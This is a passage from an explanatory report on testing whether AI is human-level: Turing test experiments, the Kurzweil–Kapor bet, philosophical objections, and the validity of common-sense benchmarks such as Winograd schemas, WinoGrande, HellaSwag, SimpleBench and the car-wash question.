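ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, and some judges took it for a human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test may now measure humanlikeness more than intelligence, which seems right. Judges in 1950 could easily have identified a machine that could not do arithmetic or discuss a poem, but judges today are more likely to identify one because it does both too well.

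### Longer conversations and better judges

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific, who had to keep talking for 15 minutes. OpenAI had by then retired GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games, or 59 per cent, with an interval of about 51 to 67 per cent. LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. The judges still could not reliably identify the two language models, even with nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute games. It is less certain that GPT-5 did better than the people, because its result was only just significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

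In other experiments, judges identified the machine much more often. Rahimov and colleagues describe a test with no time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo in 97 per cent of cases, and ten seven-minute tests on WhatsApp in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. They attribute these higher rates to the longer conversations, but the models were also older. The 15-minute experiment suggests that extra time by itself does little to help judges identify a newer model with a good persona. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where people had to tell real online group discussions from ones written by a model, the length of the discussion had no significant overall effect either.

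The judges' motivation may matter more. Rahimov and colleagues gave the same off-the-shelf model two different tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the simple test, each judge chatted with one witness for two minutes and received 50 cents whatever the verdict. In the stricter one, the judge had two chats open for five minutes, and both the judge and the human witness earned another 50 cents if the judge was right. The stricter test also used a short quiz to screen out people who had not read the instructions. The model passed the simple test and failed the stricter one. This is good evidence that the set-up can decide the outcome, but so many things changed at once that it is hard to say whether the money, the quiz or the second chat made the difference.

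The same researchers criticise Jones and Bergen for offering no bonus and for making people alternate between judge and witness, which might confuse them. They think attentive judges should have identified ELIZA as a machine more often than they did. This is a fair point, but the judges in the 15-minute experiment identified ELIZA 83 per cent of the time and still could not identify GPT-5.

Expert judges would be a stronger challenge. A contribution to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes a first round to identify good judges and a second in which only those judges face the machines. It is not obvious whom to invite, because neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably predicted a judge's accuracy in Jones and Bergen's experiments. Jones and Bergen leave tests with experts in AI or psychology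 to future work.

The best judges may not be people. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons why a judge might fail to spot a machine: its text may contain no clues to its origin, or the judge may overlook them. They asked questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstanding, and paired people's written answers with those of GPT models, using single answers rather than conversations. More than 3,800 people then judged which answer in a pair came from the person, or which came from the AI.

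The measure was *d′* ("d-prime"), a statistic for how well a judge can tell two sources apart, where 0 means guessing. When asked to find the AI's answer, people scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. When asked to find the human's, their score fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks when it judged its own answers against people's. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified GPT-5's answers with 92.5 per cent accuracy, so the answers contained clues that people mostly missed.

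*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges, on tasks ranging from conversation and captioning pictures to estimating colours. In an earlier version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), simple AI judges were better than people at telling human answers from machine ones. A system's skill at imitating people was also barely related to its scores on standard benchmarks, which suggests that neither should be used as a substitute for the other.

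Speech has been harder to fake than text, at least until recently. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgments of spoken dialogues involving nine speech systems, none of which passed the Turing test. When AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, in September 2026, it could list only earlier GPT models' results under the Turing test.

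### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a much stricter version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the winner will choose a charity to receive the $20,000 stake.

The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out, call for three judges and four candidates, one computer and three people whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews each candidate by text for two hours, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All the candidates may invent a life story. The computer has to meet two conditions:

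- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Suppose the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 4, so its median rank is 3. If the three people have median ranks of 2, 3 and 4, the computer has equalled or beaten two of them and meets the second condition.

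Each judge would spend two hours with each candidate, eight times as long as the conversations in the longer San Diego experiment. That would give the judge time to return to an earlier answer or teach the candidate something new. But three judges are a very small sample. If each judge independently had a 30 per cent chance of mistaking the computer for a person, it would fool at least two of them in about 22 per cent of trials. Holding at least three trials per session would help, but the published rules do not set how many the computer has to win. A committee with one member from each side and a third from the middle ground would have to decide that beforehand.

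When the organisers of the 2014 contest declared that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, Kurzweil talked to it himself and rejected the claim, the Daily Dot reported, although accepting it would have helped his side of a bet that a machine would pass the Turing test. He expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass.

The bet is still open. None of the experiments above would settle it, since their longest timed conversations lasted only 15 minutes. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85 per cent, in response to a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Metaculus also uses a Turing test in its criteria for general AI.

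### From fluency to general intelligence

If a machine passed under Kurzweil's rules, people would still have to decide what the pass showed. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. According to Musser's summary, they based this on language models' ability to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete" for the same reason. He adds that a model can now use other software for tasks it does poorly, so language gives it access to still more abilities.

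The extra software is a good reason to test the whole product, but it slightly weakens the argument about language. A language model can use other software to complete a task without having the skill itself, just as a person can have an accountant do a tax return without learning accountancy.

The philosopher Ned Block argued against inferring intelligence from fluent conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass the test, but all the thinking would have been done by the people who wrote those conversations. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

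The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build such a machine. In the 15-minute experiment, a typical conversation had 22 messages, about half of them from the judge. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to type on each of 11 turns, the machine would need to cover 1,000¹¹, or 10³³, conversations. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, about 4 × 10¹¹, so it cannot be storing them all and must use a method that needs less storage. Block can accept this, because he only needed the machine to be possible in principle. Testers still face a weaker version of the problem, known as contamination. A model may have memorised *some* of the answers, and the tester cannot tell which from the transcript alone.

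John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass Chinese questions under the door, and by following the rules he passes back answers that a native speaker could have written. Searle argued that the man does not understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program doesn't either, because it too only manipulates symbols by rule. Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

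This argument is unresolved, but a tester doesn't need to settle it. Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect, so no behavioural test could support or refute him. If "human-level" means doing tasks about as well as an adult, the room is human-level at written Chinese, regardless of what, if anything, understands the language. His argument matters a great deal to someone who thinks AGI must have a mind, which is another reason to ask what a speaker means by "AGI".

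In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning (NLU is natural-language understanding). *Form* is the marks or sounds of a language, and *meaning* connects the form to what a speaker intends to communicate about something outside the language. Their example is a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the people. It handles small talk well, but when the other person reports an angry bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it gives no useful help because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

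One reply is that human writing contains so much about how bears and sticks behave that a system could learn a good deal about the world from it. Another is that the conclusion covers only systems trained purely on form, whereas companies now also train many models on pictures and on people's judgments of their answers. Today's chatbots can offer advice about bears, which counts against the octopus story as a prediction but perhaps not as an account of meaning, since the advice may come from somebody else's text about bears. The story is still useful because it identifies the right kind of test question, a practical problem in an unfamiliar situation where no familiar phrase will do. Researchers proposed Winograd schemas as a replacement for the Turing test out of a similar wish to test understanding without role-play.

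*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, raises the most useful objection for test design. They separate *formal* competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from *functional* competence, using language to get things done in the world. Functional competence requires reasoning, knowledge, and keeping track of a situation and of what other people think. Their evidence includes people who can still do mathematics after losing language to brain damage, and brain scans that show little activity in language areas during arithmetic and logic problems. They judged that language models had become very good at formal competence while their functional competence remained patchy.

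A model can be much better at one of the two abilities than the other, even if they are entangled, as Agüera y Arcas believes. The San Diego judges mostly tested formal competence and social manner. Few of them asked questions that required reasoning, so their verdicts are weak evidence of how well the models reason.

Judging a claim of *human-level* AI requires comparing the system with people, but the system doesn't have to pretend to be a person. Some researchers would give up imitation altogether. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an August 2026 article in *Science* which objects that the focus on human-like intelligence still influences discussions of AGI, long after researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark. That objection goes too far for anyone who has to judge human-level claims.

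### Languages other than English

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treated the number of languages a model can use as part of its generality. The San Diego results don't show how well a model would do across languages, because a persona built on English internet slang will not help much in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mainly in Nigeria. Most languages have far less text for a model to learn from than English does.

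OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, gives the model's scores on a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which human translators had put into 14 languages. GPT-5 got about 91 per cent in Spanish, 88 per cent in Swahili and 81 per cent in Yoruba, so it made about twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in Spanish. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on a harder exam with identical questions in 29 languages. It found larger gaps, of up to 24.3 per cent, between languages with plenty of training text and those with little. These models are now a year or more old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

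A translated exam is also an imperfect test of a language. *Global MMLU* (Singh et al., 2024) found that 28 per cent of the questions in the original English exam required culturally sensitive knowledge, much of it Western. A Nigerian student fluent in Yoruba might do badly on questions about American law because she never studied it. And a model can choose the right multiple-choice answer without being able to write a natural sentence, let alone hold a conversation.

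A three-party test with native speakers as judges and witnesses would measure conversation more directly, if it used a persona suited to the language and a weak program as a control. A model that did poorly could still be at human level, since most capable adults cannot speak Yoruba either. But if the definition compares the model with people who have the relevant skill, the baseline for Yoruba is Yoruba speakers, and a win rate from English conversations cannot replace a comparison with them.

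## Testing common sense with question sets

A judge in a Turing test can spend five minutes on small talk and never learn whether the witness knows that water runs downhill. With a question set, every system answers the same questions, and the marker does not have to decide who seems human. Most common-sense sets are multiple choice, which makes them easy to mark but also gives a machine several ways to score well without the knowledge they are meant to test.

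### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which he named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, describe a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. This is the standard example:

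- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

Readers take "it" to mean the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The grammar is the same in both, so grammar can't explain the difference. Readers seem to rely on knowing that an object won't go into a container if the object is too large or the container is too small.

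The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what is too large (or too small), offering both nouns as answers. A program that always chose the noun nearest to the pronoun would answer "the suitcase" for both sentences. That answer is right for one and wrong for the other, so the program would average 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list the rules for a valid schema:

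- The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
- Each contains two noun phrases and a pronoun.
- The natural reading gives the pronoun a different referent in each sentence.
- The meanings of the words do not rule out one of the nouns. A pair about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic is invalid, because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic.
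- Word association does not give the answer away. A pair about a racing car that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast or so slow is invalid, because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together.
- People understand both sentences easily, ideally without noticing that the pronoun is ambiguous.

Satisfying all of these rules at once is hard. Davis wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. He and his colleagues had to abandon one that began "Tom's books are full of mistakes" and then called "some of them" either foolish or worthless, because people speak of foolish mistakes much more often than of foolish books. The collection eventually reached 285 sentences, and researchers often report scores on the first 273.

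### From guessing to 90 per cent

The only contest took place in 2016. Its first round used 60 single pronoun problems instead of matched pairs. The organisers took these problems from existing texts because schemas were slow to write. One source was *Little Women*, in which Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own. The reader has to work out that "she" is Mrs. March, because the baby already is the mother's own. Six systems took part. The best got 58 per cent right, so the organisers awarded no prizes and did not hold the second round, according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

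Even 58 per cent may have been luck. If every problem had two options and all six entrants had guessed at random, there would have been about a 54 per cent chance that at least one of them got 35 or more of the 60 right.

Scores on the original schemas then rose very quickly. Kocijan and colleagues give these results for the 273 sentences:

| Date | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A rule-based program that searched for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
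| May 2019 | BERT, a language model, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with training on a larger set of similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no special training | 88.3% |

No one had to write down facts about suitcases for the language models. In one common method, a program replaces the pronoun with each noun in turn and uses the model to calculate which of the two resulting sentences is more probable. A model trained on a vast amount of text will usually give "because the trophy is too large" a higher probability than "because the suitcase is too large".

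Whether RoBERTa's 90.1 per cent is human-level depends on which people it is compared with. David Bender tested people on 143 of the schemas in 2015, and they got 92.1 per cent right. In other studies, people scored 86.5 and 96.5 per cent on the 273-sentence set, one score below RoBERTa's and one above.

### WinoGrande

The larger set that RoBERTa trained on was meant to make the test hard again. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write 77,000 questions modelled on Winograd schemas, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Other workers checked the questions, and about 53,000 passed.

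The researchers then used a program called AfLite to remove questions that a machine could answer from patterns in the wording. It worked in several steps:

1. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, set those aside, and used the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. Each classifier then guessed the answers to the questions outside its sample.
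3. If at least three-quarters of the guesses about a question were right, the question became a candidate for removal. The program removed up to 500 of the easiest candidates.
4. It repeated the process until few candidates remained.

AfLite removed a pair of questions about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can solve both by matching "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored". AfLite left 12,282 questions. People scored 94.0 per cent on the test portion, and the best model scored 79.1 per cent.

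The human figure is a majority vote of three crowd workers on each question, which hides many individual mistakes. If each worker had the same chance of being right on every question and they erred independently, a single worker would have been right only about 85 per cent of the time. Their errors probably overlapped, since a confusing question tends to mislead more than one person, so the true figure for one person is likely to be between 85 per cent and the majority-vote figure. Each machine was scored on its own answers, without a majority vote.

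By 2021 a system called UNICORN had scored about 91 per cent on the filtered set. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of the set's questions broke the original rules. One describes a waiter who could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square". By their count, 56 per cent of the filtered questions had lost the other question in their pair, and so lacked the protection that pairs give against simple tricks.

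All of these scores come from systems that are at least five years old, and they are already so close to the human baselines that neither question set could be much use for testing the models of 2026. Metaculus, however, still includes a Winograd pass mark in its criteria for general AI.

### Why the authors gave up on their test

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped create the challenge, co-wrote "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge". They and their colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as they had intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They say their main mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to do so too.

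They published this verdict only after machines had passed, so one could accuse them of changing the standard, but other researchers had made the same objection years earlier. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis to predict that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of problem without solving the problem of understanding. The same year, Ed Hovy said this kind of problem was the sort of thing a smart graduate student could figure out. The first system to do much better than chance came from Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student.

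The questions themselves also had faults. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) examined whether high scores on such tests show common sense, and found that simple word patterns were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs but rarely trees, so a program can tell what "it" refers to without following the story.

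A high score was therefore weak evidence of common sense, but this doesn't prove that the models lacked it. A tester who wants better evidence has to look for particular faults.

### Has the model seen the questions?

Contamination is easiest to detect when a developer publishes the training data, because testers can search it for the questions. Most developers of leading models don't publish theirs, so testers often reword the questions and compare scores. A lower score on the reworded questions may mean that the model had memorized the original wording and was relying on that instead of understanding the questions.

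Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, tried this with the 1,267 WinoGrande questions whose answers are public. They moved the blank to the end of each sentence, with language models drafting the new versions and people choosing and correcting them. All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the new versions. The researchers also rewrote 100 of the old Winograd sentences, which are all over the web, and 100 questions from WinoGrande's test portion, whose answers have never been public. The results for Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, were:

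| Questions | Exposure in training data | Original | Rewritten | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Winograd sentences (sample) | Probably high | 88% | 66% | 22 |
| WinoGrande test questions (sample) | Probably none | 79% | 70% | 9 |
| WinoGrande questions with public answers | Probably low | 78% | 70% | 8 |

Contamination may not explain the whole of each drop, because the score also fell by 9 points on questions that the model had probably never seen. Gevers and colleagues checked two older families of models whose training data is open. One training set contained 22 of the WinoGrande questions, mostly because academic papers had quoted them, and the models did not do significantly better on those. The other contained none, yet the score of the largest model trained on it, Pythia 12B, fell from 63 to 52 per cent.

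Part of the explanation may be that the two versions were scored differently. For the original sentences, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the words after the blank. The rewritten sentences had no words after the blank, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers themselves. The paraphrases were also imperfect, since three annotators unanimously accepted only 85 of a sample of 100.

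The unseen questions therefore serve as a control. If rewriting lowers the model's score by 9 points on them and by 22 on the old Winograd sentences, perhaps 13 points of the second drop come from familiarity with the originals. This estimate is rough, because each sample has only 100 questions and the two kinds of question differ in other ways. But it is better than attributing all 22 points to familiarity, and it supports the view that exposure inflated scores on the old set much more than on WinoGrande.

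### Do the options give the answer away?

A tester can check whether the options give away the correct answer by showing them to the model without the question. If they don't, the model should do no better than random guessing.

The clearest failure is HellaSwag, a popular set in which a model reads the start of a description of an everyday activity and picks the most sensible of four endings. Its creators took the descriptions from video captions and how-to guides. They used an early language model to write the wrong endings, and kept those that fooled the machines of 2019 but looked absurd to people. *HellaSwag* (2019) presents the set as a replacement for SWAG, an earlier set on which people scored 88 per cent. Machines at first scored less than 60 per cent on SWAG, but BERT soon reached 86.

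Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the descriptions and gave models only the endings. On average, the models made the same choice as they had with the descriptions 68 per cent of the time. All ten models compared answered the same 18 per cent of the questions correctly from the endings alone. Chizhov and colleagues then ran the check on other sets with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. These sets included PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and the English part of Global PIQA, a manually corrected, multilingual version.

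| Set | Guessing | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79% | 65% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86% | 77% |
| Global PIQA, English | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 59% | 50% |

On Global PIQA, the model scored only 5 points higher with the question than with the options alone. WinoGrande passes the check, but its options are single words, which give a model little information to guess from. Gemma also did poorly on WinoGrande even with the questions, so removing them could not lower its score much.

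Without the description, the models often repeated their wrong choices as well as their right ones. Contamination could explain the repeated right choices, because a model might have memorised the correct endings, but it would not explain the wrong ones. Chizhov and colleagues blame the quality of the endings. One wrong ending recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats", which a reader can reject without seeing the question. A model can also guess some answers from their length. The small model Llama 3.2 1B was right 72 per cent of the time when the correct ending was the longest, and 59 per cent of the time when it wasn't.

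### Are the answers right?

The remaining check is to have someone read the questions, which is slow for a set of 10,000. Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 10,042 of HellaSwag's public validation questions and their intended answers. People labelled a sample separately, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

The model marked 8.0 per cent of the questions as having more than one correct ending, and 1.1 per cent as having a better ending than the official one. It marked 85.1 per cent of the questions as having an implausible wrong ending, and 30.9 per cent of the descriptions as having spelling or grammar mistakes.

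These faults affect scores differently. Absurd wrong endings make a question easier, while mistakes in the description or the correct ending make it harder. If a question has two correct endings, even a perfect reader has to guess which is the official answer. Suppose such a reader picks between them at random and never chooses an official answer that is wrong. The reader would lose about 4 points on the ambiguous questions and 1 on those with wrong official answers, for a score of about 95 per cent. If a model scored 99 per cent, it would be worth asking how it picked the official answer so often when two endings were equally good.

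The share of questions found faulty depends on what the reviewer counts as a fault. A 2023 blog post by Edwin Chen, which Chizhov and colleagues cite, found errors in 36 per cent of a sample of 300 HellaSwag questions. Gevers and colleagues read through the 1,267 WinoGrande questions and discarded 82, or about 6 per cent, for breaking the rules.

Chizhov and colleagues see some value in HellaSwag, because the official answer is the best one for most questions and better models tend to score higher. But they think it measures a mixture of abilities, so a company should not use HellaSwag scores to choose the model with the most common sense.

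### SimpleBench and the models of 2026

SimpleBench is a newer set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. A question in this style might give the speeds of two cyclists in great detail, mention in passing that one of the bicycles has no front wheel, and ask who arrives first. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page says the questions are not especially hard for people to understand but were designed to be difficult for the models of the time.

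Nine people set the human baseline of 83.7 per cent. Tabbit, a web browser company, says on its page *SimpleBench* (2026) that they were native English speakers with at least school-level mathematics, and that each answered 25 random six-option questions.

Models have caught up quickly. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7 per cent, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 76.4 per cent. The introduction on SimpleBench's own site still says that people outperform every model tested, the best being Claude Fable at 81.9 per cent. A later copy of the leaderboard, which Tabbit dates to 8 September 2026, has two models above the human baseline:

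| System | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 86.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro (OpenAI) | 86.5% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 81.9% |

Tabbit labels these figures "unverified", so they need confirmation before anyone relies on them. Even if they are exact, they do not show that the best models outperform people. Nine people answered 25 questions each, giving 225 answers. If those answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the human score would run from about 79 to 89 per cent, and every model in the table falls inside it. The real uncertainty is larger, because nine people are a small sample and one careless participant could lower the average noticeably.

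The leading models appear to do about as well on these questions as a small group of ordinary adults. That is a large change from two years earlier, and the claim that such questions defeat the best models is out of date. SimpleBench is therefore close to saturation, at least for comparing models with people.

The more questions the project has kept private, the better its scores resist contamination. Tabbit notes that SimpleBench publishes a question file and its code, and a developer could have trained a model on anything in that file. The test's construct validity is also uncertain. People who know that a test contains tricks read more carefully than they would in daily life, and a model that has learned to expect tricks may do well without having much more common sense.

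### What question sets leave out

Davis keeps a list of common-sense benchmarks, which had 157 entries when he and his co-authors wrote about the defeat of the Winograd schemas. In a 2023 survey cited by Chizhov and colleagues, he found that quality problems were common across more than 100 such benchmarks. Even a benchmark with perfect questions would leave out much of common sense.

The Winograd schemas cover physical, spatial and social situations, but only one of them deals with what one person knows about another's beliefs. They don't cover ethical choices, such as how to share scarce resources, and have almost nothing about farming or about crafts such as knitting, where a person has to know how stiff and flexible things behave together. They don't even cover pronouns very well, because they leave out cases like "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where most people know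 at once who "they" are although the sentence never mentions them.

A more serious gap is that each set tests only one use of common sense. Knowing that a large object won't fit in a small container helps a person understand a sentence about a trophy, follow a film in which someone packs a bag, load a van, or write a program for a robot that fills boxes. A model could apply this knowledge correctly to the sentence but fail to apply it to the other tasks. Kocijan and colleagues therefore doubt that any set made of many small examples of one simple task can adequately test common sense.

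They suggest longer tasks, such as reading a whole document and answering open questions in one's own words, or following spoken instructions for an unfamiliar task. An examiner could also question the system interactively, which would keep some of what Turing liked about conversation. All of these are harder to mark than multiple choice, and almost none of the sets on Davis's list allowed free answers. He and his colleagues advise testers to ask about concrete things, because AI systems at the time were more likely to make mistakes about a pot knocked off a counter than about whether machines can be conscious.

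### A checklist for a valid set

A question set can still be a useful part of a test of common sense if the tester takes some precautions:

1. Write new questions for each round of testing, and have several people answer them before any model does. Discard those on which careful people disagree. If a report needs examples, take them from questions that are no longer in use, because the WinoGrande questions found their way into training data through academic papers.
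2. Write the questions in matched pairs, where a small change reverses the answer, and give credit only when the system gets both halves right. A system that guesses between two options will get both right a quarter of the time, not half. The same principle applies to the car-wash and sibling-counting questions that testers vary one detail at a time. Then hide the questions and check that a model does no better than chance with the options alone.
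3. Describe the human baseline: how many people took part, how the tester recruited them, what language they speak, and what instructions and pay they received. Report individual scores and not just majority votes. With 100 people answering 25 questions each, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points, if the answers were independent, compared with nearly 5 for SimpleBench.
4. Keep the questions and answers private. This is harder than it sounds, because testing a model through a company's online service means sending the questions to the company. The tester needs a written promise that the company will not train on them, or should use each question only once.
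5. Score reasons as well as answers. Some researchers asked for this as early as 2013, and Kocijan and colleagues report that models which chose the right answer to a Winograd schema often could not even pick the right explanation from a list. Those results are several years old, but the method still separates a lucky answer from an informed one. It has a cost: *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) points out that lists of explanations make the questions harder to write, and that free explanations are harder to mark. Two people should therefore mark each explanation without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the tester should publish how often they agreed.

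## Testing common sense by varying one question

A question set shows how often a model goes wrong, but seldom why. A wrong answer may be an accident, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and might get the same question right next time. One odd phrase in the question may have caused the error. Or the model may have a gap in its common sense, in which case it will fail on similar questions too. A tester can distinguish these causes by asking the question many times and then changing one detail at a time.

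### One question, ten runs

In the best-known example of 2026, someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. According to Jo (2026) in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted the question in February after Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral had all told him to walk.

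Within days Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, ran a much larger test. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, describes how the company put the question to 53 models with no other instructions. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times:

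| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

Some of the single-run results were flukes. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories, which take energy to replace with food. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time. GLM-4.7 was wrong on the single run but right in six of the next ten.

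Ten runs are still very few. The usual formula for a margin of error breaks down with so small a sample, and for ten correct answers out of ten it gives no margin at all. The *Wilson interval* copes better. If a model is right in a proportion *p* of *n* runs, its 95 per cent interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

For GPT-5, with *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 10, the interval runs from about 40 to 89 per cent, so GPT-5 could be right on this question less than half the time or nearly nine times in ten. For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²), or 10/13.84, so ten out of ten only excludes rates below about 72 per cent. Excluding rates below 95 per cent takes 73 correct runs in a row.

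By the same arithmetic, a score of zero out of ten is compatible with a success rate as high as 28 per cent, so the results don't establish Wunderlich's claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that scored zero.

### How people answered

Some readers objected that people would fail this question too. Opper therefore had Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options. Of these, 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person.

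However, the human figure is the share of people who chose "drive", whereas GPT-5's is the share of runs in which one model chose it. Most of those people would probably give the same answer if asked again.

The human figure is also a poor baseline. Wunderlich mentions no screening of the participants and describes them as having "two buttons and no time to think". If everyone who paid attention chose "drive" and the rest clicked at random, it would take 57 per cent of participants clicking at random to produce this result. If the inattentive people instead noticed only "50 meters" and clicked "walk", 28.5 per cent would be enough.

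The question is also odd, because people who want to wash a car don't normally ask whether to leave it at home. A cooperative listener may therefore look for a more sensible meaning, such as that the car is already at the car wash.

Opper has a commercial interest in the result. Wunderlich recommends giving models better context and describes a success using Opper's own features to do this. But the company offers the data for download, and independent researchers have found the same failure.

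### Changing the distance

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated what the wrong answer depends on. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received 18 prompts, with six wordings each of questions about washing a car 100 metres away, filling the tank 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away.

The models did not write their answers. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers added "Final:" after the prompt and read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". Their score is the *log-odds*:

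*s* = ln *p*(walk) − ln *p*(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking, a negative one means it favours driving, and zero means it finds the two equally likely. The odds of walking over driving are *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the score. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged +2.2 on the car wash question, or odds of about nine to one for walking. The score also shows how strongly a model favours the wrong answer. The much smaller Qwen3-4B averaged +13.8, or about a million to one.

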